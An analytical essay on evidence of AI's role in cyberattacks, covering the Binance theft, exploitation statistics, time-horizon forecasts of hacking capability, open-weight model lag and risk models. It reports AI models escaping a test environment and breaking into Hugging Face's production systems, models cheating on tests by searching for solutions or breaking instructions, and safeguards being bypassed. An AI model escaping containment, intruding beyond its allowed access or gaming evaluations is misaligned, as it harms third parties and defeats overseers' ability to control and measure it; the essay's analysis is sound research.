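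Beaumont's position goes further than his evidence. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident data show attackers breaking in by classic methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". The data do refute the idea that AI had replaced these methods. But an attacker can use AI to find the unpatched device or write the program that steals the password, and investigators would still record a classic method.

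### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, before Binance had published its findings, Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) reported a warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also linked the theft to AI, which he said was making hacking "so much easier".

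Binance's incident report described a patient operation that relied heavily on deception. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence:

- In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
- In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
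- On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises payments, and emptied five online wallets of one currency within four minutes.

The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the attackers used the victim's own AI tool to get a credential for deploying software. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the security executive Ori Segal considered the tool the only new part of the attack and thought the other steps needed no AI.

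Segal's reading fits the published facts better than Zhao's. The attackers may also have used AI of their own, for instance to write the malware or to fake the video call with the company's supposed chief executive, but nothing published so far shows that they did. Greig (2026) notes in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves moved the money in thousands of seemingly automated transactions, but an ordinary script can do that without AI. North Korea denies the FBI's accusation.

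Whether Binance's tool gave the attackers any uplift depends on what else they could have done from the second engineer's computer. If that computer already had access to the other developers' systems, the AI may only have saved time. If only the AI tool had that access, Binance had created a new way in by installing it. The size of the theft doesn't help settle the question, because it depended mainly on how much money the wallets held.

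Attackers have used victims' own AI tools in other cases too. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program that checks infected computers for AI tools and uses any it finds to search for configuration files. Such attacks may become more common because more companies install AI, even if the attackers' own models don't improve.

### Trends in exploitation and ransomware

Statistics on many attacks avoid relying on striking cases, but they usually don't record whether AI was involved, so analysts can only check whether the trends are what they would expect if AI were helping attackers.

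| Measure | Recorded | Likely effect of AI | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) | Shorter, as models turn patches into exploits | More zero-days, slower patching, groups sharing exploits |
| Median time for one criminal group to hand access to another | over 8 hours (2022), 22 seconds (2025) | Shorter | The first group installs the second group's malware in advance |
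| Zero-days seen in use | 100 (2023), 78 (2024), 90 (2025) | More, and by less wealthy attackers | Better detection, attacks that combine more flaws, spyware companies |
| Median time before the victim learns of an intrusion | 11 days (2024), 14 days (2025) | Longer if AI helps attackers hide, shorter if it speeds up the attack | A different mix of attackers |

AI probably didn't cause most of the decline in exploitation times, though that decline seems to be the most dramatic evidence of its effect on real attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* sets out the times. They fell by 70 days in total, and 64 days of that decline had occurred by 2024, when the best published result was an agent that could exploit some known flaws from their descriptions.

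A single very early attack can make the average negative, so an average of −7 days does not establish Kutscher's claim that attackers "routinely" strike before a patch exists. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be −7 days. A better test of AI's effect would leave out zero-days and measure only how quickly attackers exploit flaws after a patch, since a model can work from the patch only once it is public.

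The 22-second hand-off is automated, but the automation needn't involve AI. According to Kutscher, the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the first infection, so the partner has nothing left to set up.

The zero-day figures come from Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counts flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. If zero-days occurred independently, chance alone would typically move a total of this size by about nine in either direction, so the rise from 78 to 90 isn't evidence of a trend.

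If AI made zero-days easier to obtain, ordinary criminals should use more of them. Charrier and colleagues attributed ten to financially motivated groups in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. In 2025, commercial spyware companies accounted for more zero-days than state espionage groups for the first time. Their sales give more buyers access to such flaws, but AI isn't necessarily the cause. A flat total doesn't rule out an effect from AI either, because Charrier and colleagues can count only the zero-days that somebody detects. Many of the routers and security appliances that attackers favour can't run the software that would detect an intrusion.

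Ransomware payments would be a natural measure of damage, but they depend on the victims as much as on the attackers:

total paid = number of attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

AI might increase the number of attacks, particularly on small organisations that weren't worth the effort before. Total ransom payments would then rise while the average payment fell, provided the same share of victims paid. But that share can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If attacks increased by half while the share fell from 40% to 25% because more victims had backups, the total would fall by 6%, assuming the same average payment. The total could also rise without AI. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups, which should make more victims pay.

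Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most still stemmed from basic human and organisational failures. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but it covers only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated. Even if its conclusion is right, AI may have helped attackers exploit those failures sooner.

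All these figures end in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before the rise that the NCSC has observed since September. They are reasonable evidence that AI hadn't transformed attacks by the end of 2025, but they can't show what effect the models of 2026 have had.

### Models that left their test environments

The models of 2026 have broken into real companies, though not on behalf of criminals. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models, running with reduced safeguards, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Anthropic and Google had disclosed similar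 incidents by September.

Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description because the models were following instructions to find complicated routes through computer systems. OpenAI had removed safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

These accidents show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, since nobody had built Hugging Face's systems as a test or planted a route through them. They also qualify Woodward and Rogoyski's own conclusion that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That was true of the criminal and espionage campaigns they reviewed, but good maintenance can't remove a flaw that nobody knows about. The models' success rate is unknown because developers disclosed the intrusions but not how many attempts failed.

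Such intrusions aren't yet common among criminals, perhaps partly because attackers mostly use weaker models. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers can use open-weight models instead, and when British and American government testers examined one of these, Kimi K3, in July, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. But on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of what the program did, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20.

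## Forecasting from trends in capability tests

The public learns of real attacks months after they happen, but testers can give a new model the same tasks as its predecessors within days of its release. Many forecasts of AI's hacking ability therefore extend a trend in test results. A common measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and others soon applied it to hacking.

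### How to calculate a time horizon

Testers first measure or estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on all the tasks and record where it succeeds. Most models succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so the testers fit a falling curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, and e is the constant of about 2.718. β is the task's difficulty, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the minutes an expert needs, so a task that takes the expert twice as long is one unit harder. θ is the model's ability on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions.

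When a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The 50% horizon is therefore the task length at which β = θ. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be easier by 1.39/a units:

H₅₀ = 2^θ minutes
H₈₀ = 2^(θ − 1.39/a) minutes

A model's horizon depends on the success rate the tester chooses. Suppose a model has an ability of 5.9 and a slope of 0.6 (invented figures). Its horizon is 60 minutes at a 50% success rate and 12 minutes at 80%. It would also complete about one in five tasks that take an expert five hours.

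A model's time horizon also depends on the test. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. The model may take more or less time than the experts.

To get a trend, forecasters plot the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fit an exponential curve:

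H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

### Three series and their doubling times

The software engineer Sean Peters made an early estimate of the growth in the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, in a self-funded project titled *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). He combined five sets of tasks, ranging from commands that take an expert half a second to a contest problem that took the first team to solve it 25 hours. He fitted the trend to seven leading models released between 2019 and mid-2025.

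Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that his project led to the founding of Lyptus Research. Lyptus repeated the work with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI has its own series, based on self-contained hacking tasks that it also uses to compare models.

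| Series | Horizon of a recent model | Doubling time | Source of the expert times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 6 minutes (50%) | about 5 months since 2019 | mostly estimates made with AI help |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 3.1 hours (50%) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | ten professionals |
| AISI, November 2025 | not given | 8 months | timed experts and estimates |
| AISI, February 2026 | 16 minutes (80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 | timed experts and estimates |

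Lyptus calculated its two doubling times from the same data, using different starting dates. A forecaster should use 5.7 months if they believe that progress sped up permanently around 2024, but has reason to use a longer doubling time if they think the last two years were unusual. The existing data can't show which view is right, because both fit it.

Peters and Lyptus cover nearly the same years, but their long-run doubling times differ by a factor of two. The main reason seems to be GPT-2, the 2019 model that starts both series. Running Peters's trend backwards from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about three hundredths of a second, far below the shortest task he used. Lyptus gives it 30 seconds. A lower starting point makes the line steeper, so Peters's five-month estimate depends heavily on a model that could do almost none of the tasks. Peters also entered zeros for the two oldest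 models on the hacking contests without running them, which was reasonable but adds no information about how those models differ.

AISI made its two estimates only three months apart, and it treats the drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration. Part of the drop may come from the choice of dates, since the later estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. METR's results for software engineering offer some support, because AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from them over the same period. But hacking and software engineering overlap, and many of the same models appear in both series, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between two unrelated measurements.

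### What a small difference in doubling time does

Over 24 months, AISI's two estimates give very different forecasts:

2^(24/8) = 8
2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34

If a model has a one-hour horizon today, its successors would have a horizon of eight hours in the first case and 34 hours in the second. A forecast for six months ahead is much more reliable, because the two doubling times then give growth of 1.7 and 2.4 times, a difference within the measurement error.

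AISI also checked how much its estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over two years, even that narrow range implies growth of between 28-fold and 58-fold.

Such calculations are easy to get wrong. At a doubling time of five months, a six-minute horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in just over three and a half years and 168 hours in about four and a half. Peters writes that it could reach a full week in a little over five years.

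### From six minutes to three hours

Placing the results of Peters and Lyptus side by side suggests astonishing progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, according to Clark's *Import AI 452*, an AI newsletter. That is 192 minutes, or 32 times the six minutes that Peters had found:

log₂(192 / 6) = 5 doublings

Peters's best models came out between April and June 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the five doublings would have taken eight to ten months. At Peters's rate, the horizon would have grown to only 18 to 24 minutes in that time.

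Most of the difference comes from the measurement. Extending Lyptus's trend since 2024 back from 3.2 hours suggests that its method would have given about an hour for the models of mid-2025, ten times what Peters found. That implies a factor of about three from real progress and about ten from changes in the test. The split is rough because the newest models were above Lyptus's trend line, so progress may have been faster than the line implies. But even AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would explain only a factor of 4.4 over ten months.

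At least three things changed between the two studies.

- **The tasks.** Lyptus added two sets based on flaws in real software, so its longer tasks no longer all came from hacking contests.
- **The expert times.** Peters based his estimates on the hardest contest tasks, for which he used the time of the first team to solve each one. These were some of the world's best players, often working in groups. In the comments on his post, he agreed that this could be a significant reason for his short horizons.
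- **The budget.** Peters stopped a model after 15 or 25 uses of its tools and gave it a single attempt. Lyptus allowed two million tokens.

Errors in the expert times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizon. If every expert time is too short by a factor of five, every horizon is too short by the same factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time is also wrong if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the testers time half-hour tasks correctly but put five-hour tasks at ten hours. As models progress from half-hour to five-hour tasks, their measured horizon grows twentyfold while their true horizon grows tenfold, so the estimated doubling time is too short.

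The token budget can matter as much as the model. The horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. This 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. The researchers conclude that they are probably still underestimating the rate of progress.

The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, states that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. Retrying failures raises the success rate even without more tokens, from 50% to 75% if the model has an independent 50% chance at each attempt. A clean comparison would repeat every task at both budgets.

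### Running out of long tasks

A model's curve is well defined only if the model fails often enough. AISI's collection has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures on the long tasks, almost any high value of θ fits the results, so they give a lower bound for these models' horizons but almost no upper bound.

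Six tasks are also a small sample of the tasks that take an expert a day. A model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing all six chosen at random. AISI notes that a larger set might include long tasks that are easier or harder for AI. It has timed few experts on the six longest tasks, and more than half of the times in the whole collection are estimates.

AISI's token limit delays this problem. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But with the limit, a model that needs half as many tokens for the same task will get a longer horizon, even if it could do nothing new under a more generous limit.

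Saturation can also begin well below a score of 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60 to 70% of them can be used to take full control of the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as the highest possible score. If that ceiling is right, a model that scores 52% has already achieved four fifths of the possible score, and later models can gain only 13 percentage points. A forecaster who expects a ceiling of 100% would mistake the coming plateau for a slowdown in AI.

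### Contaminated tests and cheating

Many models were probably trained on public hacking tasks and their solutions. Peters considers this nearly certain for his tasks. This contamination distorts the trend as well as the scores, because newer models' training data is more likely to include the solutions. For example, a 2025 model could have been trained on solutions to a 2023 contest, which GPT-2 predates. This makes the measured doubling time too short. Private tests such as AISI's are less prone to this error, which is one reason to give AISI's series more weight than Peters's.

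Models can also obtain answers during the test. Peters caught several models searching the web for published solutions, until he restricted their internet access. More recently, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it broke its instructions to get correct answers. If testers count such answers as successes, they partly measure the ability to find forbidden shortcuts. That ability may be useful to an attacker, but the time an expert needs for the intended solution is then the wrong measure of the task's difficulty.

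Faulty tasks, by contrast, lower scores. Peters found that some tasks in existing collections were impossible to solve. Including them understates every model's capability, especially that of the best models, because they fail the fewest other tasks.

### Two models above the line

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, performed well above the trends that AISI had estimated in November and February. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a law.

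Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result by combining about fifteen hacking tests into one index, in which harder tests take over as easier ones become saturated. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's hacking tasks and ranges, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. It also mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI found no public, unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so nobody can yet fit a comparable trend to that skill.

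The wide interval shows that one model is weak evidence about a trend. A model three months ahead of the trend could be an ordinary fluctuation, while one 13 months ahead would make most forecasts from 2025 useless. The Astra models' later success on Zero Energy suggests that the jump wasn't isolated, but forecasters can't add that result to the curve because success on one range doesn't give a time horizon.

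### Scoring a forecast for Cybench

A forecast published before the results are known tests trend extrapolation better than a good fit to old data does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted scores on Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from professional-level contests.

They worked in two steps. The first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The second predicts the test score from that rating:

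z = c·x + d
y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g·z + f)))

Here x is the release date, z the Chatbot Arena rating and y the share of tasks solved, while c, d, f and g are constants fitted to past models. The second formula flattens near 100% because y can't exceed that, whereas the rating has no upper limit.

Pimpale and colleagues first tested several methods on past results from 38 models, predicting later scores from earlier ones. The two-step method had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, against 12 or 13 for predicting from release date alone. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, and the researchers acknowledged that they knew little about accuracy over longer periods.

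They made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best publicly reported results. The second is the right one to compare with developers' published scores.

| Forecast for the best results | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 66% | about 82% in November 2025 |
| Date of a 90% score | December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | essentially saturated by Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

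The 82% is Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which Peters cites in an update to his project. It comes from a subset of the tasks, so the score on the full test may have been somewhat different. A curve through the two predictions would have reached 82% around July 2026, about eight months later than Opus 4.5 did. In the nine months after the forecast, models made the progress Pimpale and colleagues had expected to take about 17 months.

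The prediction for 90% was little better. If "essentially saturated" means at least 90%, models passed that mark no later than the first month of the 95% interval. The interval extended more than two years after the best guess but only eight months before it, so it left more room for slower progress than for the faster progress that occurred.

Pimpale and colleagues had identified the most likely cause in advance. They had fitted the formulas almost entirely to models that improved through more initial training, and warned that reasoning models might progress faster than predicted. The faster trend that AISI later measured also begins with reasoning models. A statistical interval covers the scatter of past results around a curve, but not a new method that changes the curve. The forecasters had no data with which to include that risk in the interval.

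One forecast on one test is too little evidence to reject the method. The forecast was right that scores would rise quickly, and a person who planned for a score of 66% in January 2026 would have been better prepared than one who assumed no change. Cybench is now saturated, so it can't provide another useful check.

### The lag of open-weight models

Because developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model, forecasters want to know when such models will be able to do what the best closed models do now. The lag, L, is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about equally well. If the horizon of the best closed models doubles every D months, then

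open-weight horizon / closed horizon = 2^(−L/D)

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models had a horizon 36% to 55% as long as that of closed models in mid-2026, compared with 23% to 41% in 2025. If closed models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability.

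The estimated lag of open-weight models depends on the type of test. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because there are many of them. But the ranges are closer to a real attack, so the longer lag may better indicate when open-weight models can carry one out.

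| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | time horizon (Lyptus) | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | index of hacking tests (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. All these estimates are between four and seven months, which is good agreement for such different methods. But each lag is the gap between two release dates, so a release that comes a month late changes it by a month. The table therefore doesn't show whether the lag is getting longer or shorter.

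Open-weight models may also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but they don't help on The Last Ones if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

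### Kimi K3 and the first test of the estimate

AISI's July post left out Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because its parameters weren't public yet. AISI then tested the model with its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much the lag depends on what one counts.

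| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | not given |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 |

ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, so a model can score 32% without completing a full exploit.

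Mythos Preview, a closed model, first completed The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, first did so about three months later, in July. But Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, and it completed none of the exploits. A forecast of when open-weight models will match a closed one therefore has to specify whether a single success counts as a match.

AISI cautioned that the lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the April jump. If open-weight developers reproduce it at the usual delay, they should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they stay on the old trend, the date moves to between March and June 2027, because Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend.

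Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. By the company's own figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice the score of GLM-5.2 (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals*, 2026). An Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.

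Barry's estimate doesn't support full equality between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, because six or seven months before August was January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, since GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less often and on easier flaws. Fasano and colleagues also work for a competitor of Zhipu that argues for restricting such models. The first possibility, a match by November, had therefore come true for the type of ability but apparently not for the level.

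### When a developer chooses the lag

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed hacking material from the training data and from the practice environments used in later training. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

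Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while Kimi K3 had scored 33%. This undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because general programming skill is enough for much of the work. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures before the parameters were public. Anyone who can train the published model further may be able to restore some of the removed skill.

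Such rapid improvement is a problem for forecasts based on the lag. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, and the company announced it only three months after Kimi K3. A forecaster who expected the next big gain to require a new base model would have predicted too late a date for it.

The lag could also grow for political reasons. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. If the final rules cover published model parameters, Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models, might have to withhold their most capable ones. Trends in past releases cannot predict that decision, so a forecast should give one date for when open-weight models will reach a given capability if open release continues, and another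 if it is restricted. If it continues and the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would be as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

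## Estimating attacks and damage from measured capability

An analyst can't estimate damage in dollars from time horizon alone, because damage also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how many of their attacks succeed and how much each successful attack costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first systematic attempts to quantify all four.

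### The risk equation

Their estimate of yearly damage is a product:

damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They estimated each factor first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then adjusted it according to how well a model scores on hacking tests. Their worked example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by criminal groups of about ten people:

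10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

About $650,000 of the damage per success is the cost of recovery. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. If AI doubled the average ransom, the damage per success would rise by only a fifth.

Murray and colleagues checked these figures against the criminals' income. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If the roughly 3,000 people they assume are in the business all earned that much, victims would pay about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to the $813 million recorded for 2024. The check supports the figures in combination but not individually, because twice as many attacks with half the success rate would produce the same income. AI could affect the number of attacks and their success rate very differently.

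As in the calculation for network attacks, the probability of success is itself a product. It multiplies the chances of completing each step once the previous one has succeeded. In the ransomware example, the attackers have a 65% chance of moving from the first machine to others and a 90% chance of collecting the data they want. If AI made data collection certain to succeed, the overall probability would rise by only 11%. The researchers therefore didn't ask experts to adjust the probabilities of steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

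### From test scores to dollars

The researchers link test scores to the factors through a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The network starts from the hardest task a model can complete on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Arrows lead from there to factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing each step.

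No data connect a Cybench score with the number of ransomware groups, so experts have to judge how the two are related. Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached estimated ten factors for models that could complete tasks at five levels of difficulty, which meant 50 estimates each. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed the results and then estimated again. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

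The human panel covered only the ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

| Attackers | Attack | Estimated effect of 2025 AI on damage |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | phishing to redirect a firm's payments | largest rise |
| One to three criminals | data theft with bought passwords | rise |
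| One to three criminals | stealing passwords to sell | rise |
| Criminal group of ten | flooding a service with traffic | rise |
| Criminal group of ten | ransomware, smaller firm | rise |
| Criminal group of ten | ransomware, large firm | fall |
| Leading state-level hackers | sabotage of a smaller power company | rise |
| Leading state-level hackers | sabotage of a large power company | rise |
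| Most capable states | espionage | fall |

Here "2025 AI" means models that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The estimates were higher for a model that solved everything on both tests. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and more skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than others.

The two falls are probably not real effects. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average from a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b:

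average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert estimates that the most likely number of attackers is 10, with limits of 1 and 100 (all these figures are invented). The average is then 23.5. If the expert expressed more certainty by narrowing the limits to 5 and 20, the average would fall to 10.8 and the estimated damage would fall by more than half.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times as large as theirs. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. They are also very imprecise. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' 90% range is $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with 2025 AI, which largely overlaps the range of $30 million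 to $2.9 billion with a model that solves both tests completely.

### The weakest assumptions

The model's most serious omission is any new response by defenders as attackers improve with AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by expecting attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but the assumption that defenders will not respond becomes less realistic the further ahead the forecast goes.

The tests also fit several factors poorly. Neither measures deception, although phishing, which relies on it, shows the largest rise. The researchers tied the size of ransoms to Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, and they acknowledge that the connection is weak. Now that models have essentially saturated Cybench, the factors tied to it can't reflect further progress.

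Treating each step as a success or failure leaves out attackers who succeed but leave traces that help the victim recover. The baseline is also flawed, because incident data rarely include failed attacks and some costs vary widely from year to year. In one survey, the average recovery cost for firms of roughly this size fell from $1.5 million in 2024 to $638,000 in 2025, a change that could easily hide an effect of AI.

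Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but recommend the results for comparing risks. Even the comparisons need care, because changing the width of a range can turn an estimated rise into a fall. The equation is more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who disagree about AI and ransomware can use it to find out whether they differ over the number of groups, the success rate or the damage.

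### Where in the attack AI saves most

In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed for particular steps of an attack, rather than the damage attacks would cause. They choose typical kinds of attack, find the steps in each that take the most resources, test models on those steps, and combine the savings into a score for the model. They started from more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in attacks, and settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days.

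To see why the expensive steps matter most, suppose an attack costs $100,000 and AI makes one step ten times cheaper.

| Step (invented costs) | Without AI | Target research ten times cheaper | Exploit ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Developing the exploit | $70,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Delivering and installing it | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
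| Extracting the data | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $91,000 | $37,000 |

The same tenfold saving cuts the total by 9% in one case and 63% in the other. In general, if a step accounts for a share f of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − f + f/k)

The saving can't exceed f, however large k becomes. Once the exploit costs $7,000, extracting the data becomes the most expensive step, and cutting the exploit's cost tenfold again would reduce the total by only $6,300.

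Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach, without AI. They called a step a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

| Step | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the means of attack | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
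| Acting on the final objective | 18% | 5 |
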